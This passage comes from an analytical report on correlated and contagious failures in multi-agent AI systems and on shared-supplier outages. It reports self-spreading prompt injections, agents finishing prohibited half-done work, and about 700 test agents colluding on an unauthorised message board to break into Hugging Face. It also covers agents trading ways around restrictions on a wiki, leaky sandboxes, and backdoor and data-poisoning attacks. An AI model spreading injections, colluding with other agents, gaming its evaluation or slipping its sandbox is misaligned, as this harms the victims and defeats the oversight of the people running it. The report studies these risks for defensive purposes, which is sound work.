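The number of agents compromised at the start makes a large difference to the comparison with the formula. At a growth factor of 1.5, a single compromised agent would lead to about 57,000 after 27 rounds on average and fewer than 290,000 after 31, so it could not be expected to reach nearly everyone in that time. From a starting share of one in 1,024, the round-by-round equation with β = 1 and δ = 0 predicts that 96.25% of agents are compromised at round 22, and the simulation recorded 96.23%. Nearly every chat that could pass the image on must therefore have done so, and hardly any agents can have recovered. Reaching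 the same share from one agent would have taken about 17 more rounds.

Recovery was rare because an agent lost the image only when ten newer ones had pushed it out of the album. In smaller tests with 256 agents, the researchers cut the album to two images. After 16 rounds, 44 to 56% of agents were producing the harmful output, compared with 78 to 90% with ten images. It took about 23 rounds to reach 90% with two images, compared with 17 or 18 with ten.

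The short album did not limit the spread for as long as the formula implies. An agent receives an image in half of its rounds, so two new images arrive in about four rounds, which implies a δ of about 0.25. With β = 1, the share of compromised agents should settle near 50%, but it passed 90%. This is probably because once most agents are compromised, most incoming images are also copies of the attack, so they no longer remove it from the album. Gu and colleagues suggest keeping β at or below 2δ as a provable defence, but that works only if δ does not fall as the compromise spreads.

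The simulation is now mainly of historical interest. The agents only chatted about pictures, and the software copied each image exactly from one album to the next. The researchers prepared the attack with full access to the model. Ordinary written instructions, and instructions written into an image, compromised no agents. The attack still compromised nearly all of 256 agents divided equally between two models, but the researchers had prepared that image against both.

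### Spread through shared files

Each assistant in *Share-Borne AI Virus* works for one person and acts only when that person asks it to read, write or edit a file. The assistants cannot write to each other, but people pass the files on as part of their normal work. The attacker plants instructions in one file. In the main experiments, the attacker also runs an outside service that puts a fresh copy of the attack into any draft a compromised assistant sends it.

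The researchers tested four models, and every assistant in a run used the same model. They first simulated 36 workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people over 10 to 20 time steps. They then simulated three groups of 30 people over up to 60 time steps, each with three planted files.

| Model | Adopts the attacker's goal after reading an affected file | Assistants reached, groups of 3–12 | Runs with a chain of at least four assistants | Assistants reached, groups of 30 | Early R, groups of 30 |
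|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 24% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 44% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 61% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 76% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

The early R covers only assistants compromised within the first 15 time steps. It was above 1 for every model, but each value is based on only 19 to 30 assistants and one run in each of the three groups. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest value largely because a single assistant compromised 19 others, so the ranking by R means little.

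Although R started above 1, the number of compromised assistants in the groups of 30 rose roughly in a straight line, by about one every two time steps. In the *Agent Smith* simulation, every agent chatted in every round. Here, the 30 assistants carried out about six tasks each (about 190 in total), and a compromise typically took ten time steps to pass from one assistant to the next. In the smaller groups, when a clean assistant read a file, the file carried the attack only 18 to 55% of the time, depending on the model. Most assistants that read an affected file adopted its goal, so the spread was limited mainly by a lack of exposure.

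The linear growth seen in this group of 30 may not hold among a million assistants. Starting from three planted files, the outbreak could grow only about tenfold, too little for a long exponential phase. R had already fallen below 1 between time steps 16 and 30, as clean assistants became scarce. The researchers had also designed the schedules so that outbreaks would neither die out at once nor reach everyone too easily.

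The spread was very uneven. Of the compromised assistants in the groups of 30, 53% passed the compromise to nobody, while the most prolific fifth accounted for 69% of all transmissions. The three that compromised the most others (19, 16 and 12) were also the most widely read, meaning that more assistants read their files than any others in their runs. Among assistants with at least five tasks, the widely read were about as likely to become compromised as the rest (93% against 92%), but others were more likely to catch the compromise from them. They acted as hubs even though nobody had given them a supervising role.

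A file can also keep spreading a compromise after its writer has stopped. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single file directly compromised 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and the chains it started accounted for 22 of the run's 30 cases. In another run, the first assistant to read a planted file never adopted the goal, but three others that read it later did. Clearing an assistant's memory leaves the files in circulation, and any of them can compromise it again.

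### What gets lost on the way

Both attacks spread more easily because they were copied exactly. The album software preserved every detail of the image, and the attacker's outside service repaired the planted text at each step. Without such help, agents have to reproduce the attack themselves, and they often summarise it, reword it or leave it out.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested an attack without the outside service, on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attack fully compromised 21% of assistants, meaning that they remembered both the attacker's goal and how to pass it on. It reached a second assistant in 30% of runs, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. The rates fell mainly because assistants that had the attack in memory often left it out of the files they wrote. They omitted it from 32% of files at the first step of the chain and from about 65% at the second and third. The researchers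 treat these rates as a lower bound because they made only a modest effort to find a version that spread well.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied a form of spread that depends even more on the agents' cooperation. They gave one agent a belief and a drive to promote it, then watched whether others took it up through ordinary conversation. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. An agent counted as compromised only if its final memory file clearly promoted the belief.

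When the first agent could write to all the others, whether they adopted a belief depended on the belief and the model. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the belief in AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune, though Haiku did adopt benign beliefs. When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, far fewer agents adopted the belief. Much of the spread in the fully connected team had come directly from the first agent, which kept sending messages. Counting compromised agents in such a team is therefore a poor way to judge whether a belief can keep spreading without the agent that introduced it.

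In the second setting, agents meet in pairs, exchange messages and then lose the conversation, keeping only their files. A compromised agent then meets a new clean one, in chains of up to ten hops. If the belief passes to the other agent in a fraction p of meetings, the number of agents holding it tends to grow when each compromised agent meets more than 1/p others. If p is 20%, for example, each must meet more than five.

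Some beliefs survived the whole chain almost unchanged. In other chains, the message kept spreading at about the same rate, but its content changed. A message about the dominance of the United States turned into a note about the computer system the agents ran on. The agents mixed the message with their existing instructions, and each retold it in its own words. An attacker gains little from a message that no longer serves its original purpose, but a count of affected agents would not show the difference.

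Harmful content generally spread less than harmless content in both studies. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the tests in the table used mostly harmless goals, such as a false belief about a user's taste in drinks. When the researchers gave every run a goal that threatened security, the share of runs with a chain of four fell from 24% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attack still reached a second DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistant in 89% of runs.

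Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such beliefs are a real but currently limited risk. Newer and more capable models tended to resist better, with exceptions, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. The other study gives less reason to rely on a model's own resistance. Finding a version that spread took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so resistance seems to have made an attack harder but not impossible. The researchers stopped searching on a stronger model, Grok 4.6, after 571 trials because of the expense, and did not try the most capable assistants.

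### Continuing what another agent began

All of these experiments start with an attacker. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) ask whether one agent's own misstep could spread in the same way. They distinguish between coming up with an unsafe plan, which may be very rare, and adopting one received, which may be common.

Even a rare misstep becomes likely in a large enough population. If each decision has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of at least one misstep in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is one in 100,000 and 1,200 agents make 100 decisions each, that chance is about 70%. How far a misstep then spreads depends on how readily other agents follow it.

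To measure this, Wu and colleagues built 20 tasks in which an agent could take a specific prohibited action. They gave each model an ordinary version of each task, a direct request for the prohibited action, and half-finished work in which that action was the next step. A modified model with weakened refusals had produced the half-finished work, and they told the tested agent only to continue it.

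Across the four model set-ups in the main comparison, agents carried out the prohibited action in 0 to 5% of ordinary tasks and 40 to 95% of half-finished ones. The rate for half-finished tasks was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than for direct requests. Some agents will evidently finish a harmful task that they would refuse to start.

Each model attempted each version of each task only once, so "0 to 5%" means no more than one case in 20. Twenty cases are far too few to estimate how often agents go wrong unprompted. The half-finished work also appeared as the agent's own history, and an agent might be more suspicious of a message from someone else. The experiment covers a single handover and does not test whether the second agent would pass the plan to a third, so Wu and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cascade and caution against estimating R from their rates.

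Wu and colleagues also looked for links that designers had not intended. Developers often test many agents in parallel, each in its own software container, and assume that the agents cannot communicate. In one of the 14 such set-ups they examined, the default settings let a program in one container read new messages from another. A second set-up blocked the same kind of connection. A group of agents may therefore have links that nobody planned.

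### The message board of July 2026

Evidence of spread outside simulations is thin. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that self-copying injections emerged while it was training its models against attacks, but that they had no effect outside simulated tools. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 506 posts with injections aimed at AI readers appeared within 72 hours, but this count does not show how many agents acted on them.

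The largest known case of agents joining in an unsafe act had no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

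The board was a hub, but the figures alone do not show that the idea of attacking spread from agent to agent. At least three explanations are possible, and they can overlap.

The agents' similar actions may have had a common cause. They faced the same kind of test, and OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to one internal research model that used misaligned strategies on difficult tasks. Copies of one model given the same problem could separately arrive at the same plan. The agents' shared interest in the scoring program fits this explanation.

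The agents certainly coordinated to some extent. Traffic on the board averages almost 60 messages and files per agent, and Wu and colleagues describe agents using it to exchange information and organise their activity. Coordination can make an attack more effective even if every agent had already decided to take part.

Contagion would mean that agents attacked because they had read about the attack, and would otherwise have kept to their task. The half-finished-work experiment makes this plausible. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, so if there was contagion, using the board was not enough to cause it. Some may have resisted, and others may never have read the relevant messages.

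The totals of 1,200 and 700 fit all three explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing when each agent first read about the attack, what it had been planning before then, and when it joined. Comparing these agents with copies of the same model that faced the same test but never found the board would help even more. If those copies attacked about as often, a common cause would be enough to explain the decision to attack. If they almost never did, contagion would be much more likely.

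It is uncertain how the agents found the board. Wu and colleagues consider four possible explanations: a hidden channel between the test environments, common inputs, independent discovery, and information that was already public. They raise the same question about a second episode, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki and used some of them to exchange answers and ways around restrictions.

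The explanation affects which preventive measures would work. Closing the board early would have interrupted contagion or coordination, but it would not have removed a common cause, because each agent would still have had the same model, the same test and the same reason to attack.

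## Why do copies of one model fail together?

Suppose ten copies of one model check a company's invoices on separate computers that can't communicate with each other. A German supplier writes one thousand two hundred and fifty euros as "1.250", and all ten copies read it as one euro and twenty-five cents. They make the same mistake because they have the same weakness and received the same input. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

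### A common cause without contact

When copies share a weakness, a common cause such as the same input can make them all fail even if the transmission rate β is zero. The damage depends on how many copies meet the input and how reliably it triggers the weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, separately from failures that cascade from agent to agent.

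As with the message board of July 2026, an observer can tell a common cause from contagion by checking when each agent failed and whether unconnected copies failed too. It also helps to check whether other models failed. A common-cause failure tends to affect only copies of one model, unless other models have the same weakness, while a false claim can pass to any agent that trusts the sender, whichever model it runs on.

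A common cause and contagion can also work together. When all agents run the same model, a message that compromises one of them will probably compromise its neighbours too, so a shared weakness raises β on every link. This helped a single image spread through almost a million copies of LLaVA-1.5.

Common-cause failures are hard to notice because agreement usually counts as evidence. If three engineers separately declare a bridge safe, people trust that judgement more than if only one had. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when copies of a model all make the same mistake, the operator sees several confident checks with the same result, just as they would if the answer were correct.

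### How many judges ten copies amount to

The error correlation, r, measures how strongly two agents tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. Suppose two agents are each wrong 30% of the time. If r is 0, the second is wrong in 30% of the cases where the first is wrong. If r is 0.679, the second is wrong in about 78% of those cases, so it catches fewer than a quarter of the first agent's mistakes.

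The same number shows how much a larger group is worth. Suppose N agents each make errors with variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

σ²/N × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The average of M independent agents has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of independent judges:

**N / (1 + (N − 1)r)**

If r is 0, this is N, and if r is 1, it is 1 however many agents there are. For values of r in between, it cannot exceed 1/r. The table uses two correlations measured in one study, 0.679 between copies of the same model and 0.396 between different models.

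| Agents | Effective number, r = 0 | Effective number, r = 0.396 | Effective number, r = 0.679 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With r at 0.679, going from ten agents to a hundred adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of one independent judge. The formula comes from survey sampling and assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. It describes how much an average varies, so it gives only a rough idea of how often a majority vote will be right.

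### A prediction market of copies

Both correlations come from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible outcomes, and the price serves as the group's forecast. This works well when the traders' mistakes are independent and cancel out.

The researchers filled such a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The agents took turns trading for three rounds per question. Each saw the current price and bought shares in its preferred answer only if its stated confidence was higher than that price. Every agent started with $100 and carried its balance across 50 questions, so successful agents could place larger bets later.

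The market was right on 67.6% of questions, with a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, while a single agent was right on 70.2%. Begin and colleagues write that the market failed to match the single agent, but the difference is within the margin of error, so the result supports only the weaker conclusion that ten traders did no better than one. In a further test, markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents all scored between 66.0% and 69.6%, and the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

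These traders could influence each other through the price, so contagion might explain part of their agreement. The researchers also ran agents separately, using four small models from different developers. Copies of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.679, ranging from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral, compared with 0.396 for pairs of different models. In the markets without saboteurs, the correlation between Llama traders was between 0.60 and 0.68, not much higher than the 0.588 without contact. Most of their correlation therefore seems to come from a common cause.

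Training is part of the cause. Developers often train a model first to imitate sample answers and then to favour the kind of answer that received higher ratings. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, this second step, called preference training, raised r from 0.56 to 0.80. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it raised r from 0.47 to 0.75, even as accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. The researchers think preference training concentrates a model's answers on a single response, so separate runs give the same answer more often.

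Making the copies' answers more random has the opposite effect. Raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered r from 0.85 to 0.54 and reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. At 1.5, r fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%. The agents were disagreeing more, partly because they were making new mistakes.

The numbers may not hold for other tasks or for frontier models. When a question has only two possible answers, two agents that both get it wrong must give the same answer. Questions about popular misconceptions may also produce an unusually high r, because many models have learned the same misconceptions from human writing.

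### The same mistakes from different vendors

Different models, with an r of 0.396, are still far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in many more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 349 mostly open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. Each leaderboard has more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions.

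The researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, they chose the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same one 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

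Two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. A shared architecture added almost 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. In the paper's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, rising to about 74% when both are one standard deviation more accurate. Buying the best model from each of two vendors may therefore bring less independence than a buyer would expect.

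When both models in a pair were wrong, some pairs almost always gave the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models did so on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of the mistakes they shared.

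Shared errors affect the common practice of using one model to grade another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. In tests on Helm, graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family. They underestimated stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

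### Better for each firm, worse for both

Adding more copies of a model brings little benefit, and switching to a shared model can make a whole group worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that this can happen without any unusual event, even when the shared model is more accurate than what each member used before. In their main model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking.

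A simplified case with two firms, one outstanding candidate and several ordinary ones shows how this can happen. Each firm's own reviewer recognises the outstanding candidate 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. The reviewers make mistakes independently of each other. A firm gets the candidate if its method recognises her and the other firm hasn't already hired her. The table gives a firm's chance of getting her.

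| The firm uses | The other firm uses its own reviewer | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewer | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring the candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and each ends up with a 35% chance. If both had kept their own reviewers, each would have had a 37.5% chance, because two independent reviewers both miss her only 25% of the time, while the shared algorithm misses her for both firms 30% of the time.

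The example depends heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent. If those errors had a correlation of 0.2, the reviewers would together miss the candidate 30% of the time, and the advantage would be gone. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to such models in general in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Human recruiters also share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with a foreign accent.

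The losses in the original paper's examples are small too. In one case, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the people hired were worth about 4% less. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found that the effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors, and that under another a firm can do better by using the same ranking as a competitor.

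Later work finds limits on how bad the outcome can get. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result showing that when firms choose freely among shared and independent methods, the best possible total is at most twice what they achieve by following their own interests. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. Neither result covers an attacker who looks for the shared weakness.

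A shared algorithm can even do better than separate ones if it combines their information. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose value each firm could estimate only with some error. Hiring was best when a shared algorithm averaged all the firms' estimates, slightly worse when firms used separate estimates, and worst when a shared algorithm had only one estimate. But someone has to pay for the separate estimates, and when the average is wrong about a candidate, every firm makes the same mistake.

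The same paper gives a stronger argument against monoculture, based on how groups learn. In another simulation, 1,000 people took turns choosing between two options, always picking the one with the better record so far. If everyone saw the same record, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option and never learn that it was better. Groups with separate records were more likely to produce enough evidence between them to identify it.

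### Rejected everywhere

For the people a model judges, an average loss of 4% matters less than whether the same person loses every time. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) call this repeated failure outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*. They compare the share of people failed by every system with the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three systems each wrongly rejected 10% of applicants and their errors were independent, all three would wrongly reject only one applicant in a thousand.

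Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models that rated real CVs. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain all of the 20%.

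Hedden and Raghavan object that exclusion from interviews differs from exclusion from work. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will be without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere moves on to the next person on its list. The shared algorithm changes who the ten are, but it is not obvious that it makes a particular social group more likely to be excluded.

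This reply works for jobs because their number is limited, so when one person is rejected, someone else can be hired. It does not work for the invoices, where every copy can be wrong at once and no one gains a correct payment as a result. It also would not work for a security check that lets the same harmful file through on every computer.

### Damage inherited from upstream

Copies can inherit a weakness from the data or the model they came from. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing on the same person depends on where the error comes from.

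Training involves chance, such as in a model's random starting values. If a mistake comes only from this chance and occurs in 10% of training runs, three separate runs will all produce it 0.1% of the time. But if the mistake comes from the data, training again on the same data will probably reproduce it.

If one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual career path, a training sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the group's members, no matter how many models there are or how accurate they are on everyone else. Developers would need a sample of about 4,600 people to get that chance below 1%. Real datasets are much larger, but they can also lack much rarer groups, and a biased collection method can leave a group out however large the dataset is.

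An attacker can deliberately create a shared flaw by poisoning a model's training data. The poisoned data can teach the model a false association, or a harmful behaviour that appears only when a certain signal is present. Other developers may then adapt that model for banking, medicine or customer service. Their products all start from the same altered parameters, even though they have different names and never communicate with each other. Further training may weaken the planted behaviour or leave it intact, and ordinary tests will miss it if they never include the signal. Correcting the original dataset does not repair models that have already been trained on it.

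Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became fond of owls too. Harmful tendencies passed on the same way, and the effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning steps instead of numbers.

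The researchers did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. The signal therefore seems to lie in statistical patterns that affect only closely related models, not in any meaning a reader could find in the numbers. This makes common origin a risk in itself, because a developer who trains a model on a related model's output may import that model's flaws even after checking every line. A model from another family could learn from the same data without acquiring them.

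### How much agreement is too much?

Models' errors can be correlated because some questions are harder than others, so correlation alone does not prove that the models share a weakness. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, and on any given question, one model's mistake does not make the other's more likely. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each model is wrong 30% of the time. If all questions were equally hard, both models would be wrong on 9% of them, but here both are wrong on 13%, which gives a correlation (r) of about 0.19.

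*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this objection to earlier measurements, including those of Kim and colleagues. The researchers analysed answers from the same two leaderboards with a statistical method from educational testing, which predicts each answer from the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. They also gave every answer option its own difficulty to account for especially tempting wrong answers. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

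Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so a more flexible baseline is not always better. The estimates also depend on which models are compared, and monoculture is hardest to detect when nearly all of them are alike. When the researchers looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because questions that all of the models got wrong counted as hard. The correlation appeared once they added models from other companies that could answer some of those questions.

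Part of the finding holds for the Hugging Face models. When the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These largely matched who had built the models and which family they came from, but not overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. For Helm, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or so similar that the method could not detect the similarity.

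Kim and colleagues' finding that agreement rises with accuracy is probably their least secure result. Accurate models make most of their mistakes on difficult questions, where one wrong answer may be close enough to right to mislead any capable model. The near-perfect agreement between text-unicorn and Palmyra is harder to explain this way, since other pairs on the same leaderboard agreed far less.

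Separate runs of one model have no influence on each other, so their r of 0.679 comes entirely from the model reliably getting some questions wrong and others right. Some of the questions it gets wrong would be hard for any model, but pairs of different models had an r of only 0.396 on the same kind of question, so general difficulty cannot easily explain the whole figure. When votes are counted on questions like these, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent judges, whether the questions are hard for every model or only for that one.

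## What happens when many organisations or agents depend on one supplier or platform?

Organisations can share a weakness without running the same model if they all use one company's security software, chat agent, message board or network gateway. A fault or an attacker at that company can then reach all of them. One of the largest recorded cases was caused by a fault and did not involve AI.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

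Many large organisations protect their computers with Falcon, a product of the security company CrowdStrike. Falcon's sensor runs on each computer and regularly receives new information about attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update meant to collect data on new attack techniques. The update had a defect that the company's checks had missed, and it crashed the computers that loaded it. According to CrowdStrike's *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), it affected only Windows computers that were online between 04:09 and 05:27.

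CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the effects on the public were much larger than the percentage suggests because many of the companies that use CrowdStrike run critical services.

Withdrawing the CrowdStrike update protected computers that had not yet received it, but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. The harm in this case was loss of service, but an attacker who controlled such an update channel could reach the same computers just as fast.

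### A chat agent with access to hundreds of companies

The theft of access tokens from Drift in August 2025 lasted longer because nothing stopped working. Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To record those conversations, it needs access to the business's customer database, which is often hosted by another company, Salesforce. Each business grants access once, and Drift then holds a token, a digital key that works without a password.

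Attackers stole these tokens and, according to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, used them from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, which ended the access for every customer at once. Salesloft's investigators later found that the attackers had been inside the company's code repository between March and June.

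The main harm was exposed data, and it continued after the tokens stopped working. The attackers searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other systems, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

The attackers used permissions that hundreds of companies had given to one supplier, and Salesforce's systems treated the attackers' requests as if they came from Drift. The attackers did not need to mislead the AI model behind Drift, so making it more resistant to planted instructions would not have helped. The number of victims depended on how many customers had connected Drift, and the damage to each on how much of its data Drift could read.

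### One database behind 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, kept its members' data in a single database. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that a configuration mistake let anyone on the internet read and change that data. The database held about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, some 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Moltbook fixed the mistake within hours of hearing from Wiz.

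These figures measure what an intruder could have taken, which may be far more than anyone took. The 1.5 million tokens also overstate the number of people at risk, since Wiz counted only about 17,000 human owners behind the agents.

Data was exposed, and anyone with an agent's token could also post in its name. Anyone who could change the database could rewrite agents' published posts, which many other agents would read. An attacker could therefore have shown a planted instruction to a large number of agents without first compromising any of them.

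### A library meant to reduce dependence

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to models from many providers in one format. Developers use it partly to avoid relying on one provider, since they can switch models without rewriting their software. But a program that can call several providers needs a key for each, and LiteLLM often runs where those keys are stored.

In March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a Python library, on the public index from which Python programmers install software. The added code collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed it. The index's operators blocked both versions within hours. LiteLLM's maintainers thought the attackers had probably got in through a compromised security scanner that the project used in preparing its releases. If so, the compromise spread from the scanner's supplier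 to the library and then to the library's users, many of whom may never have heard of the scanner.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many organisations the attack reached. Automated systems may install the same package hundreds of times a day for one company, while a single installation on a shared server may expose the keys of many teams. Programs set to use an earlier, unaltered version did not receive the altered code. Each affected organisation had to find and replace its own stolen keys.

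### When a provider's servers stop responding

Competing AI services can also depend on the same company. On 18 November 2025, a configuration file at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, grew larger than the company's software could handle. Cloudflare's systems distributed the file across its network, and many sites became unreachable, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. A business that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once, even though they run different models from different developers.

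Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 shows how such a failure grows. It began in a gateway, a group of servers that pass users' requests to Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a change with a hidden defect on these servers. Under heavy load, the defect could use up a server's processing power and memory until the server stopped responding. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect is worse on machines with more.

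The change ran worldwide for over three months without trouble, until several events coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved traffic from Teams, its messaging service, onto the gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and US traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but its *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. Microsoft considers this combination of events normal, and the gateway would have handled it without the defect.

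When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's systems sent its users to other servers, as they do in every small failure. This time the extra traffic triggered the same defect in those servers. If the total load stays the same, losing 14% of the servers increases the load on each remaining server by about 16%, losing half doubles it, and losing 80% makes it five times as large. According to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive in less than two hours. Safeguards should have confined the failure to one part of the gateway, but a separate problem stopped them from working, and the failure spread around the world.

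The servers shared a weakness, and the rerouting that normally keeps the service available spread the overload that triggered it.

Recovery took far longer than the initial failure. Queued requests overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back online, and Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure. Its usual methods for undoing a change were also too slow because this change was months old. Engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code, then took servers offline in groups to install it and restart them. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* puts the disruption at nearly 20 hours, while other press accounts date its end as late as the Saturday.

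Microsoft has a second gateway of a different design, and services that could move to it recovered earlier. Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook, could not move. The incident report lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant, among the affected services, so organisations lost the assistant because of a fault unrelated to its model. The number of people affected is uncertain. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* notes that the widely repeated figure of 430 million is the number of Microsoft 365 users, not the number who lost service.

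Copilot had also been among the services disrupted on 23 July 2026. According to W.Media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026), faulty maintenance software removed critical network routes in one region of Microsoft's cloud, causing problems that lasted several hours.

The table compares the six main cases. The figures for reach count different things, so they do not rank the incidents by severity.

| Incident | Shared part | Known reach | Time course | Main harm |
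|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software and its updates | 8.5 million Windows devices | 78 minutes to spread, ten days until about 99% of sensors were back | Loss of service |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | A chat agent's access rights | Possibly over 700 organisations | At least ten days of copying before the tokens stopped working | Exposed data |
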